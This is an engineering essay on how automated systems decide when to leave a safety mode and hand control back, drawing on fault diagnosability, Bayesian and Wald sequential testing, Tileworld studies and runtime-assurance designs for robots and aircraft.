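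A safety mode can also remove the symptom and leave the cause. Suppose a motor's cooling fan breaks, the motor reaches 90 °C, and the controller shuts it off. Half an hour later the temperature is 30 °C. The reading is correct, but a switched-off motor cools down with or without a working fan. If the controller takes the low temperature as proof that the problem is over and restarts the motor, it will overheat again.

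Designers can look for this problem by asking what each observation would be if the safety mode were on and the hazard were still there. If it would be the same as when the hazard has gone, the system should ignore that observation when deciding whether to leave the safety mode. The speed of the fan passes this test, but the temperature of the idle motor does not. This check is best done at the design stage, because a system already in its safety mode may have switched off the only thing that could have shown whether the hazard remained.

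### Watching, testing and using an outside source

The simplest remedy is to keep watching with the sensors that still work. This adds no risk, and it is often enough when the hazard can go away by itself, as when a person walks out of the aisle. A sensor that works on a different physical principle from the one that raised the alarm provides more information. A camera can detect dirt on a floor that a lidar registers only as flat, and an ultrasonic sensor can detect a glass door that both the camera and the lidar might miss. Engineers can also run the main controller without letting it control the machine and observe what it would have done.

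Watching cannot reveal anything that the safety mode suppresses, such as the slipping wheel or the broken fan. It also cannot distinguish a stuck sensor from a working one if nothing in the scene moves.

A safe test action can overcome both. The controller can run the fan and measure its speed while the motor stays off. A cart can turn 10 degrees on the spot. A real box ahead will then shift 10 degrees across the lidar's view, while dirt on the lidar's cover will turn with the cart and appear in the same place as before. The turn takes a couple of seconds and distinguishes the box from the dirt, which an hour of watching might not do.

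A test action must produce different results depending on whether the hazard is still there, and even the worst result must leave the system within its recoverable region. Turning on the spot meets the second condition only if the cart has room to turn. A car that has crossed a lane line to avoid an object should not drive towards the object to see whether it is real. The system must also interpret the result correctly. Lowering the nose of Air France 447 was in effect a test, and the result was that the warning returned, but the aircraft gave the pilot no way to tell that this meant he was doing the right thing.

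A test also has to reproduce the conditions that caused the fault, which can be hard. The sensor unit from Qantas 72 had produced similar spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006. ATSB found that once the fault had begun, it continued until someone switched the unit off, and that the unit worked normally when switched on again. After the accident, engineers examined the unit's components under magnification and ran it through rapid changes in temperature and vibration, but ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset* (2009), says these tests revealed no relevant fault. A clean test after a restart is therefore weak evidence that an intermittent fault has gone, because the fault may only be inactive during the test.

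The remaining option is an outside source, such as another cart, a ceiling camera or a person who goes to look. This is most useful when the system's own sensors may be faulty, since an outside source need not share their faults. On Qantas 72, for example, the captain's display was fluctuating, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. An outside source can also be slow or unavailable, as may be the case for a spacecraft or a car in a tunnel.

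The second source also has to be actually independent of the first. An operator who looks at the cart's lidar image on a screen adds a human opinion but no new measurement. On Air France 447, ice affected several pitot probes within a short time, so having more than one did not help. On the A340 test flight, two sensors agreed but were both wrong because they were on the same side of the aircraft. Even a small chance of such a common-cause fault can remove most of the benefit of an extra sensor. Before relying on a second source, designers should list anything it shares with the first, such as a power supply, software, position, maintenance or weather.

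A system can combine these methods. It can watch continuously because that takes few resources, use a test action when its safety mode hides the evidence, and consult an outside source when its own sensors may be faulty. The warehouse cart might first wait for the glare on its camera to clear, then turn on the spot, and finally request a picture from the ceiling camera.

### How many units it takes to find a faulty one

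When parts of a system disagree, the system needs to know which of them is faulty. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966; journal version 1967), Preparata, Metze and Chien worked out the minimum number of parts needed to settle this in computers made of units that can test one another. Each test either passes or fails. A healthy unit always gives the right result, but a faulty unit may give either result, whatever the state of the unit it tests.

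Let *n* be the number of units and *t* the largest number that may be faulty. The task is to identify every faulty unit from one round of tests. Preparata and colleagues prove that this requires

*n* ≥ 2*t* + 1,

and that with this many units there is always some arrangement of tests that works. The healthy units therefore have to be in the majority.

To see why fewer units are not enough, suppose 2*t* units are split into two halves of *t*. Every test within a half gives a pass, and every test between the halves gives a fail. These results could occur with either half healthy and the other faulty, provided the faulty units happened to pass one another and fail the healthy ones. Both cases involve only *t* faults, so the results cannot distinguish them.

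With one more unit, at least *t* + 1 are healthy. Suppose every unit tests every other, and some group of units forms a closed loop in which each passes the next. If one of them is healthy, its pass is correct, so the next unit is healthy too, and so on round the loop. The group is therefore all healthy or all faulty. If it has more than *t* members, they cannot all be faulty, so they are all healthy, and their tests of the remaining units identify every faulty one.

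For a single possible fault, *t* = 1 and the minimum is three units. Three tests are enough if A tests B, B tests C and C tests A:

| Faulty unit | A tests B | B tests C | C tests A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| A | pass or fail | pass | fail |
| B | fail | pass or fail | pass |
| C | pass | fail | pass or fail |

No set of results fits more than one row. For example, if B passes C and C fails A, then A must be the faulty unit, whatever A reports about B. If all three tests fail, more than one unit must be faulty, contrary to the single-fault assumption.

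Two units cannot do this. If A and B each fail the other, either could be the faulty one. The revised MCAS is in a similar position when its two sensors disagree, which is why it has to turn itself off. (Comparing two readings is not quite the same as one unit testing another, since a comparison gives one shared result instead of two, but it leaves the same doubt.)

A unit that tests only itself is in an even worse position, because a faulty unit may report a pass just as a healthy one would. A fail does show a fault under the model's assumptions, since a healthy unit would never fail itself. A system can therefore reasonably act on a failed self-test, but it needs other evidence before it accepts a passed one. For larger systems, Preparata and colleagues prove that at least *t* other units must test each unit. If fewer than *t* do, they could all be faulty at once, leaving no reliable test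 of that unit.

If the part of a system that raised an alarm is also the only part that checks it, the system's all-clear has no guaranteed value, however many times the software repeats the check. Ending its own emergency safely requires at least one other part that can test the first, and a third if the system has to determine which is right when their results differ.

Real self-tests are better than this worst case, because manufacturers design them to catch the faults they expect, and a pass makes those faults less likely. According to the ATSB, the sensor unit on Qantas 72 had built-in tests for almost all the problems that could affect it, but none for the type of false air data that it sent, so passing them was no evidence against that fault.

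If a system can repair or replace one unit at a time, it needs fewer tests but the same number of units. With five units, up to two of them faulty, identifying both faulty units in one round takes at least ten tests. A ring of five tests is enough to find at least one of them, and the system can then replace it and test again. When an emergency leaves some time, this may be the more efficient method, as long as the fallback controller does not depend on the faulty units in the meantime.

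The model's assumptions limit how far these numbers apply to real machines. In the model, a healthy unit detects every fault in the unit it tests, while real tests cover only some faults. Each unit in the model is also either healthy or faulty for the whole round. The unit on Qantas 72 sent correct angles between its spikes, so even a perfect tester could have passed it if the test fell between them. Detecting intermittent faults takes repeated tests and a record of earlier failures, which is roughly what Airbus's oscillation monitor provides.

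The limit on the number of faults is the assumption most likely to fail in an emergency. Three pitot probes satisfy the formula for one fault, but ice can block two of them. The blocked probes may then agree with each other and outvote the good one. The model also depends on something reliable to collect and interpret the results. If the suspect computer does this job, three healthy sensors may not help.

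The formula deals with faulty parts, but a system with no faulty parts can still be unable to tell whether the hazard has gone. For example, three working cameras in thick fog will pass every test but won't show any of the road.

Finally, the number of units available can fall during the emergency. An aircraft that has rejected one of its three sensor units can still detect a disagreement between the remaining two, but it can no longer be sure of resolving it. After the accident, Airbus reviewed how the A330's computers handled other measurements from the sensor units. The ATSB reports that the review found several further weaknesses in handling repeated spikes, none of them significant, and that all of them arose when one of the three units was already out of use. A system that has just rejected a sensor should therefore require more evidence before leaving its safety mode than it would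 with all its sensors working.

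## Judging from uncertain readings whether the emergency is over

Even a working sensor sometimes gives a wrong reading, so a system can never be certain that a hazard has gone. It has to leave its safety mode while there is still some chance that the hazard remains. How small that chance should be depends on how harmful it would be to leave too early or too late.

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard persists. If the system leaves the safety mode now, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a premature exit. If it stays, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an overstay. It should therefore leave when

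*p* × (cost of premature exit) < (1 − *p*) × (cost of overstay).

The rule is easier to use with odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The system should leave safety mode once the odds that the hazard persists are lower than the loss from an overstay divided by the loss from a premature exit. If a premature exit would cause 1,000 times as much loss as an overstay, the odds have to fall below 0.001.

The loss from an overstay here means what is lost by staying in safety mode until the next chance to leave. A cart that checks again every ten seconds loses only ten seconds of work by staying, so it can be strict about when to leave. If its next chance comes only when an operator arrives in the morning, it loses a whole night of work by staying, and a somewhat greater risk of leaving too early is reasonable.

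Ending a permissive override too late can be as harmful as ending it too early, or more so. Suppose a car has crossed a lane line to avoid an object. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the car should start back as soon as the object is more likely gone than not. If staying in the oncoming lane after the object is gone is ten times worse than starting back too early, the car should start back whenever the odds that the object is still there are below 10:1, so even when there is a 90% chance that it is.

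### Five clear readings

The numbers in this example are invented. The warehouse cart has stopped for an object, and the odds are 9:1 that the object is still there. The cart's camera reports either "clear" or "blocked". The probability of a "clear" reading is 0.10 if the object is still there and 0.95 if it is gone.

By Bayes' rule, each clear reading multiplies the odds that the emergency continues by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. After one to five clear readings, the odds are about 0.95, 0.10, 0.0105, 0.0011 and 0.00012. If leaving during the emergency is 1,000 times as bad as waiting after it has ended, the odds must fall below 0.001. They are still just above that limit after four readings, so the cart can leave after the fifth.

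The common objection that nobody can reliably price an injury matters less here than it might seem, because each clear reading reduces the odds that the emergency is continuing by a factor of 9.5. A cost ratio of 100:1 needs four readings and a ratio of 10,000:1 needs six, so a designer who misjudges the ratio tenfold is wrong by about one reading.

Wrong estimates of the sensor's error rates matter more. If glare raises the chance of a false "clear" from 0.10 to 0.30, the odds that the object is still there after five clear readings are 0.028, or 28 times the limit, and the cart would need eight readings instead of five. Designers have to measure these error rates in trials with the object present and absent, which should include the conditions in which emergencies happen.

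### When all the readings may share one fault

The calculation so far treats each reading as fresh evidence. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the camera has frozen on an old picture of the empty aisle, so that it reports "clear" every time whether or not the object is there. The probability of five clear readings is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10⁵ ≈ 0.020 if the object is still there, and

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.778 if it has gone.

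The odds that the object is still there are 9 × 0.020/0.778, or about 0.23, which is a probability of about 19%. If a fault were not possible, the probability would be 0.012%.

| Clear readings in a row | Probability that the object is still there, if the camera certainly works | The same, with a 2% chance that the camera has frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 49% | 53% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 23% |
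| 3 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.012% | 19% |
| 10 | below 0.000001% | 23% |
| 20 | below 0.000001% | 33% |

After the third reading, further "clear" readings slightly weaken the evidence that the aisle is empty. A working camera facing an empty aisle should still report "blocked" about once in 20 readings, so a long unbroken run of "clear" suggests that the camera has frozen. A frozen camera's readings contain no information about the aisle, so the odds drift back towards the original 9:1 as the run continues.

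A "blocked" reading can therefore be reassuring. If the sixth reading is "blocked", the camera cannot have been frozen on the empty aisle all along. This rules out the main reason for distrusting the first five readings, so the probability that the object is still there falls from 19% to 0.2%. One more clear reading then brings the odds below the limit. Instead of waiting for a "blocked" reading by chance, the cart can turn its camera towards a shelf and check that the camera reports an obstacle. In either case, the camera could still freeze later.

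To reach the limit with five clear readings from this camera alone, the chance of a frozen picture would have to be below about 1 in 13,000. Few designers could show that for an ordinary camera, so adding other sensors is usually more practical. Suppose the cart has three sensors of different types, each with the same error rates and a separate 2% chance of being stuck. Five clear readings from each of two sensors lower the odds to 0.006, and five more from the third lower them to 0.00015, well below the limit.

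But the three sensors must not share a fault. If there is a 0.1% chance that a shared fault, such as a bug in the program that collects their readings, makes all three report "clear", the probability that the object is still there after the same 15 readings is 1.9%. The shared fault is 20 times less likely than a fault in any one sensor, but it accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk.

### Checking until one check passes

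A system can also make a premature exit with sensors that never get stuck, if it checks repeatedly and leaves at the first pass. Suppose each check has a 0.1% chance of clearing a hazard that is still there, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false clearance in *n* checks is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 9.5% for 100 checks and 63% for 1,000. At ten checks a second, the rate at which the rover's decision module works, 1,000 checks take less than two minutes. The system will probably release itself into the hazard, and the log will show that it did so after passing a test that is 99.9% reliable.

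Statisticians know this problem from medical and psychological research. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a psychologist who recalculates a result after every few subjects and stops as soon as it looks significant. Even if each calculation has a 5% false-positive rate, stopping at the first significant result has a higher one. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted tests of accumulating data could raise a 5% rate to nearly 20%. Ten independent tests would raise it to 40%, but the rise is smaller with accumulating data because each test reuses the observations from earlier ones. McPherson also found that a threshold of 1.07% for each of the ten tests would bring the overall rate back to 5%.

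Designers can copy this correction if they know in advance how many checks there will be, which they seldom do in an emergency.

Requiring five clear readings in a row is better than requiring one, but it has the same weakness if the cart ignores the readings before the run. With the cart's 10% rate of false "clear" readings, the chance that five particular readings are all false is 1 in 100,000. But the chance of such a run somewhere in 1,000 readings is about 0.9%, and over a day at ten readings a second, a run is almost certain.

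The remedy is to count every reading, including the unfavourable ones. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* sets the same condition for scientists who pool evidence from several trials, who may not leave out disappointing results. For the cart, a "blocked" reading has a probability of 0.90 if the object is there and 0.05 if it has gone, so it multiplies the odds that the object is still there by 18. One "blocked" reading outweighs one "clear" reading, so the cart needs further clear readings to offset it before it can leave.

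### Wald's sequential test

A method for counting evidence this way dates from the Second World War. *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman, traces it to a problem that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis came across as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group. The problem led the mathematician Abraham Wald to develop a test for deciding after each observation whether to stop or take another. He described it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

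The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the readings so far if the hazard has gone, divided by their probability if it persists. The ratio starts at 1. For the cart, each clear reading multiplies it by 9.5 and each blocked reading divides it by 18. The designer sets an upper limit, at which the cart judges that the hazard has gone, and a lower limit, at which it judges that the hazard persists. While the ratio is between the limits, the cart takes another reading.

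The cost rule sets the upper limit for the ratio at 9,000, because the odds that the emergency is still going on have to fall from 9 to 0.001. Four clear readings bring the ratio to about 8,100, and a fifth brings it to about 77,000, which is above the limit.

This limit also controls the error from repeated checking. If the hazard persists throughout, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 9,000 is at most 1 in 9,000, however many readings the cart takes. Methods with this kind of guarantee are called "anytime-valid" because the guarantee holds whenever one stops. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares such a method with ordinary repeated testing in 10,000 simulations with no real difference to find. Ordinary testing after every batch of data produced a false positive in 16.38% of the simulations, against 2.5% for a single planned test. The anytime-valid method produced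 none, so it is probably stricter than it needs to be.

The lower limit controls the opposite error, which is concluding that a hazard persists when it has gone. If the designer accepts a 5% chance of this error, the lower limit can be 0.05, and two blocked readings at the start are enough to reach it. The cart then stays in its safety mode and stops relying on the camera to decide whether the hazard has gone. It can look for a different kind of evidence or call an operator.

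Fischer and Ramdas (2024) warn in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that many users set the limits with Wald's approximation, which does not guarantee either error rate separately. If *α* is the intended rate of false release and *β* the intended rate of needless staying, the approximate limits are (1 − *β*)/*α* and *β*/(1 − *α*). They guarantee only that the two actual rates add up to no more than *α* + *β*, and the rate of false release can be as high as *α*/(1 − *β*). The excess is small when *β* is 5%, but when *β* is 50%, false releases could be twice as common as intended. The cart uses the limits 1/*α* and *β*, which guarantee both rates.

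These safer limits require some extra readings, because the ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. The cart's ratio goes from 8,100 to 77,000 in one step, so five clear readings provide far stronger evidence than the designer asked for. Fischer and Ramdas adjust the ratio to use this excess. Their version never stops later than the one with the safer limits and often stops earlier.

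A sequential test, which can stop at any time, may be less likely to detect a real difference by a deadline than a conventional test that looks once at the end. In an example from *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) with 100 observations, the conventional test detects a certain real difference 91% of the time, while the sequential test detects it by the hundredth observation 79% of the time. This is compatible with Wald and Wolfowitz's 1948 proof that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true, because they compared average lengths with no deadline. For a system that has to decide by a fixed time, a different method might be better. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, propose one that calculates, after each observation, how likely a conventional test is to succeed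 at its planned end, and stops early if that probability is high enough. They report that it controls false positives and has nearly the best possible chance of detecting a real difference.

In its basic form, Wald's test assumes that the readings are independent, that their probabilities under both hypotheses are known, and that one of the two hypotheses is true. These assumptions can fail in an emergency. Ten camera frames taken within a second that all show the same reflection are closer to one reading than to ten. The test also leaves out a third possibility, that the camera has frozen, and would release the cart after five clear readings from a frozen camera.

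The test also assumes that the hazard is either present or absent throughout, but a cart waits because the object will probably go. Suppose the camera reports "blocked" 100 times and then someone takes the object away. The old readings still count, so the cart would need 133 clear readings in a row to reach its upper limit.

The cart can avoid this by starting a new test from time to time, but each new test adds another chance of a false release. A hundred tests, each with a risk of 1 in 9,000, could bring the total risk to about 1.1%. To keep the total for the whole emergency at 1 in 9,000, the designer can assign half of that risk to the first test, a quarter to the second, and so on. This doubles the upper limit with each restart. Since one clear reading multiplies the ratio by 9.5, three restarts raise the number of clear readings the cart needs by about one.

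### When waiting counts as evidence

If hazards of a given kind clear at a known rate, elapsed time is evidence that one has cleared. Suppose the object in the aisle is a person, and that every 20 seconds half of the people still in front of a cart walk away. After a minute, the probability that the person is still there falls from 90% to about 11%, even without any readings. Three clear readings are then enough to meet the 1,000:1 limit. Waiting alone would also meet it after about three and a quarter minutes.

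Unless someone moves a box that has fallen off a shelf, the probability that it is still there stays at 90%, whether a minute or an hour has passed. A timer that releases the cart after three minutes would be reasonable for people, who walk away, but it would send the cart into the box. The 1.2-second timer on Qantas flight 72 had the same defect, because the faulty sensor unit did not recover by itself.

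Often the system can't tell which kind of hazard it has. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the object is a person and a 20% chance that it is a box. If the cart only waits, the chance that something is still in the way never drops below 20%, because a box won't move on its own. As with the frozen camera, a fairly unlikely possibility limits how far the estimated risk can fall, however much of the same evidence the system collects.

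The longer the cart keeps looking and the object stays, the more likely the object is to be a box rather than a person. Seven out of eight people would have left within a minute, so an object that is still there after one minute has a two-thirds probability of being a box. After two minutes, the probability is 94%. This is a reason for the two-minute expiry in the cart's record of the emergency, because by then the obstacle very probably will not clear without help.

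Designers have to measure the clearance rate with the safety mode on, since people may step aside for a moving cart but ignore a parked one. Hazards can also come back, so the decision to leave a safety mode should rest on recent readings. If someone steps into the aisle every ten minutes on average, there is a 39% chance that somebody will do so within five minutes of a clear reading.

### How often to check again

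Some checks take almost no time or resources, so the system can make them all the time. Others are slow or interrupt other work, as when the cart turns on the spot or asks an operator to look, so the system has to decide how often they are worth making.

Researchers have studied a similar question in planning programs since the 1980s. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that the longer a program deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for studying such trade-offs, in which a robot fills holes with tiles on a grid while holes and obstacles appear and disappear. Experimenters can vary how fast the world changes and how the robot divides its time between thinking and acting. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend largely on the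 environment.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare a "bold" agent, which finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, with a "cautious" agent, which reconsiders at every opportunity. They found that committing to a plan was effective, even though a committed agent sometimes passes up a better option.

Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a more complex version of the world, with 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. She ran 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The more committed agents generally scored higher, and they never scored lower in the range she tested. Their advantage was small in the slowest world, where there was usually enough time to think. It grew as the world sped up, then shrank again because they also lost more by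 missing opportunities. In the slowest and fastest worlds, the difference between the most and least committed agents was not statistically significant, and in the fastest both failed at nearly everything.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), added an agent that chooses for itself when to reconsider. In their version, the agent scores by reaching holes on a grid 20 squares wide, and each hole lasts 240 to 960 time steps. They varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and the planning time from 0 to 4 steps, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps.

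The adaptive agent estimates how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated, and divides the average distance to a square on the grid by that number. If its current target is nearer than the result, it keeps going. Otherwise it reconsiders. For example, if the average distance is 10 squares and two holes have appeared, the result is 5, so the agent would continue towards a hole 4 squares away but reconsider if the hole were 6 squares away.

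When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one in slowly changing worlds but worse once the rate of change passed about 28. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance dropped the most because it made a new plan after every move. The adaptive agent then scored about the same as the bold one but needed far fewer moves. The adaptive agent also reconsidered sooner when planning was slow, which Schut and Wooldridge attribute to the world changing more during planning.

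Schut and Wooldridge found that the least committed agent did best at some rates of change, but Pollack found no such rate. Planning time probably explains much of the difference, since the least committed agent's advantage appeared when planning took no time. The two versions of Tileworld also have different tasks and measures of the rate of change, so their figures are not directly comparable.

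For an emergency, these results favour setting the frequency of resource-intensive checks by the chance that something has changed. When the cart first stops, an object with an 80% chance of being a person has a 23% chance of leaving in the next ten seconds, so an early second look is worthwhile. If the object is still there after two minutes, its chance of leaving in the next ten seconds is below 2%. The cart should then make these checks less often, or wait for a message that someone has moved the box. This approach does not apply to a permissive override, whose short lease already forces frequent checks.

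Tileworld leaves out two difficulties of real emergencies. Schut and Wooldridge gave their agent the rate at which holes appear and kept that rate constant, whereas a system in an unfamiliar emergency may have no such figure. Their agent also saw the whole grid without error, so looking more often could not produce a false all-clear. With an imperfect sensor, looking more often can produce one, unless the system adds every reading to a running total such as Wald's instead of treating each reading as a separate chance to declare the emergency over.

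## Deciding whether control can safely be handed back

A hazard can end while the machine is still in a state that its main controller cannot handle. Suppose a delivery robot swerves off its path to avoid a dog, and the dog runs away. The robot is now 60 centimetres from the path and facing a wall, but its main controller, a neural network, was trained only to drive close to the path. The fallback controller should first bring the robot back. The system therefore needs a return condition, a test that the machine must pass before the main controller resumes control.

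Designers mainly use five kinds, and some systems combine them:

| Return condition | Control goes back when | What this guarantees | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | The machine is far enough from any state that would trigger a takeover | A minimum time before the next takeover | Sensor readings, top speed and braking power |
| Simulated look-ahead | The main controller triggers no takeover in a short simulation | No takeover during that time | A model of the machine and its surroundings |
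| Short-term reachability | No possible command could make the machine unsafe within a short time | Safety for that time, whatever the main controller does | The same kind of model, and a full list of possible commands |
| Dwell time | The fallback controller has been in charge for a set time | Enough time for the machine to settle | The longest settling time found in advance |
| Planning | Returning has a better expected result than staying | The best choice, given a correct model and enough computing time | Predictions of traffic, faults and collisions, and the weights given to them |

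### Keeping a distance from the switching boundary

The rover that Phan and colleagues studied uses a distance condition. Its network gets control back when the shortest sensor reading, *d*, satisfies

*d* ≥ *m* × *v*ₘₐₓ × Δ*t* + 0.2 m + *v*ₘₐₓ²/(2*a*) + 0.01 m.

Here *v*ₘₐₓ is the top speed of 0.8 metres per second, *a* is the braking deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, Δ*t* is the time step of 0.1 seconds, and *m* is a margin of five steps. The last three terms add up to 0.41 metres, the distance at which the network loses control of a rover at full speed. The first term adds 0.40 metres, the farthest the rover can travel in five steps, so the network regains control at 0.81 metres.

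This gap between the threshold for entering a mode and the threshold for leaving it is called hysteresis. To see what it does, suppose the network takes over at exactly 0.81 metres and drives straight at the obstacle at full speed. Before each command, the decision module works out where the command would take the rover:

| Time since the return | Distance now | Distance after the next command | Takeover? |
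|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.81 m | 0.73 m | No |
| 0.1 s | 0.73 m | 0.65 m | No |
| 0.2 s | 0.65 m | 0.57 m | No |
| 0.3 s | 0.57 m | 0.49 m | No |
| 0.4 s | 0.49 m | 0.41 m | No |
| 0.5 s | 0.41 m | 0.33 m | Yes |

Even if the network drives as badly as possible, it keeps control for at least half a second. It keeps control longer when the rover starts from rest, because the rover needs half a second to reach full speed. If the network regained control at 0.41 metres instead, its first full-speed command towards the obstacle would trigger another takeover, and in a crowded field control could switch back and forth several times a second.

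A rover that has braked to a halt 0.3 metres from a wall cannot reach the required 0.81 metres of clearance by standing still. Its fallback controller therefore also picks a random heading that the sensors show to be safe, turns the rover and drives until the clearance is large enough, braking again if necessary. In a corridor less than 1.82 metres wide (0.81 metres on each side of a 0.2-metre rover), no position meets the condition, so control would never return to the network. Designers should check that the fallback controller can reach states in which the return condition holds.

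Phan and colleagues also give the distance condition in a general form, which contains what appears to be a misprint. The idea is to measure how far the current state is from the states that would trigger a takeover, and to return control if the distance is greater than a margin *ε*. This needs the distance to the nearest such state, but the printed formula has a supremum, which gives the distance to the farthest one:

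sup{*d*(*s*, *s*′) : *s*′ would trigger a takeover} > *ε*.

The printed return condition should have an infimum in place of the supremum. As printed, it would hold almost everywhere, because even a rover about to hit a wall is far from some other dangerous position at the far end of the field. A programmer who copied it could cause an accident, because the switching logic does not run the entry test on the network's first command after a return and relies on the return condition to rule out a dangerous command. The rover's own rule is unaffected, since it uses the shortest sensor reading.

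### Simulating what the main controller would do

The distance condition ignores what the network is about to do. A rover standing 0.3 metres from a wall might be quite safe if its network would steer away, but it still has to wait. Look-ahead avoids this by simulating the network's driving. Let *s*₀ be the current state, π(*s*) the command that the network would give in state *s*, and *f* a model that predicts the next state. The system computes

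*s*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₖ, π(*s*ₖ))

for *T* steps and returns control if none of the simulated commands triggers the entry test. Phan and colleagues use this condition for their artificial pancreas, with *T* set to 10. They report that the exact values of *T* and *ε* made little difference in their experiments.

If the model is exact, the simulation guarantees *T* steps without a takeover, but nothing beyond that. It also predicts a single future, which is enough only if the same command in the same state always has the same result. For less predictable machines, Phan and colleagues suggest a program that checks all possible outcomes, though this may take too much computing.

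In shadow running, a related method, the main controller keeps receiving sensor readings and proposing commands while the fallback controller drives. The machine does not carry out the proposed commands, but the system can check which of them would have caused trouble. Luo and colleagues use a simpler version in a car that runs only one controller at a time to save computing power. Before handing over control, the car starts the idle controller in shadow mode so it can catch up with the current situation.

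Phan and colleagues retrain the rover's network through shadow running. At every step under the fallback controller, the system simulates the network's proposed command for one step and scores the result. A command that would trigger a takeover scores −20,000, one that reaches the target scores 10,000, and any other command loses points in proportion to the remaining distance. The network learns only from its own proposals, because learning from the fallback controller's commands could make it drive as poorly as that controller.

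The 456 runs out of 10,000 that switched to the fallback controller produced about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested several versions of the network, driving alone from the same 1,000 starting points:

| Updates | Runs that triggered the entry test | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| About 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

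Continuing the original training for another 3 million steps helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates came from situations the rover actually got into.

These results are good evidence for retraining over a long period of service, but weaker evidence for returning control after a single emergency. Phan and colleagues suggest that control can be returned to the network with high confidence that it will not repeat its mistake. But an average emergency produced only about 156 updates, and the first 20,000, from roughly 128 emergencies, removed only about a fifth of the failures. The rover's return condition also measures only distance, so it doesn't check whether the retraining has worked. The obstacles stood in the same places during training and testing, so the network may have improved less on unfamiliar ground.

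A designer could make shadow running part of the return condition, for example by requiring 50 consecutive proposals that pass the entry test. This would detect a network that is still making the same mistake, but it would miss some other faults. While the fallback controller drives the rover, the network is tested only on situations that arise during slow, cautious driving. Once the network takes over, its own commands may lead the rover into situations that never came up in shadow mode.

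### Allowing for any possible command

Look-ahead trusts the main controller to behave in reality as it did in the simulation. SOTER, the robot-programming framework by Desai and colleagues, does not. Its return condition is that the robot has entered a "safer" region inside the safe one, defined so that

Reach(safer region, any controller, 2Δ) ⊆ safe region.

Reach is the set of states the robot could get to within the given time, and Δ is the time between consecutive checks by the decision module. The condition means that even the worst possible commands could not take the robot out of the safe region within two of these intervals. In Desai and colleagues' drone program, Δ is 150 milliseconds, so the condition covers the next 0.3 seconds.

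When the main controller regains control, no command can make the robot unsafe within 2Δ. The decision module checks again after Δ. If the robot is certain to stay safe for another 2Δ, the main controller continues. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over while the robot still has Δ of guaranteed safety left, and keeps it in the safe region from then on. This proof of safety assumes nothing about the main controller except that its commands are on the list of possible ones.

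Applied to the rover, SOTER's condition would return control to the network at a shorter distance than the distance condition does. With checks every 0.1 seconds, a rover at full speed can travel 0.16 metres in two check intervals, so the network would regain control at 0.57 metres. A rover at rest could reach only 0.32 metres per second in that time, so the network would regain control at about 0.27 metres. The distance condition requires 0.81 metres in both cases. However, SOTER's condition guarantees the main controller only one Δ in charge, compared with five steps for the rover, so control may switch more often. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and let the programmer choose Δ and the size of the safer region.

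To address overstay, SOTER separately requires the fallback controller to bring the robot from any safe state into the safer region in a finite time and keep it there for at least Δ. The safety proof does not need this requirement, but without it the main controller might never regain control. A fallback controller that only brakes would fail the requirement because it could leave the rover stopped 0.22 metres from a wall, where it is safe but too close for the network to resume control.

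The safety guarantee depends on how accurately the system calculates where the robot can go. In the drone study, Desai and colleagues assumed fixed and known obstacles, no wind, and position estimates that were accurate within known bounds. A gust could carry the drone outside the calculated set.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) go further and trust neither controller. At each step, the fallback controller proposes a plan that starts with the main controller's next command and ends in a state the machine can hold indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside. If the plan passes a safety check, the decision module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the last plan that passed.

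In this design, the main controller regains control as soon as a new plan passes the same test that decides when to enter safety mode. The machine stays safe even if both controllers are faulty, provided that it starts with a safe plan, the decision module works correctly and the model is accurate. The rule has no hysteresis to prevent rapid switching between controllers, which could make a car very uncomfortable to ride in, though still safe.

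### Waiting for the machine to settle

Switching rapidly between two controllers can also make a machine unstable, even if each controller keeps it stable on its own, because each switch may disturb the machine before it has recovered from the last one. The usual protection is a dwell time, the minimum time the system must stay in a mode before it may switch.

Suppose each switch multiplies a robot's deviation from its path by *μ*, and the deviation then shrinks at a rate *λ*. The deviation falls from one switch to the next only if the dwell time satisfies

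*T* > ln(*μ*)/*λ*.

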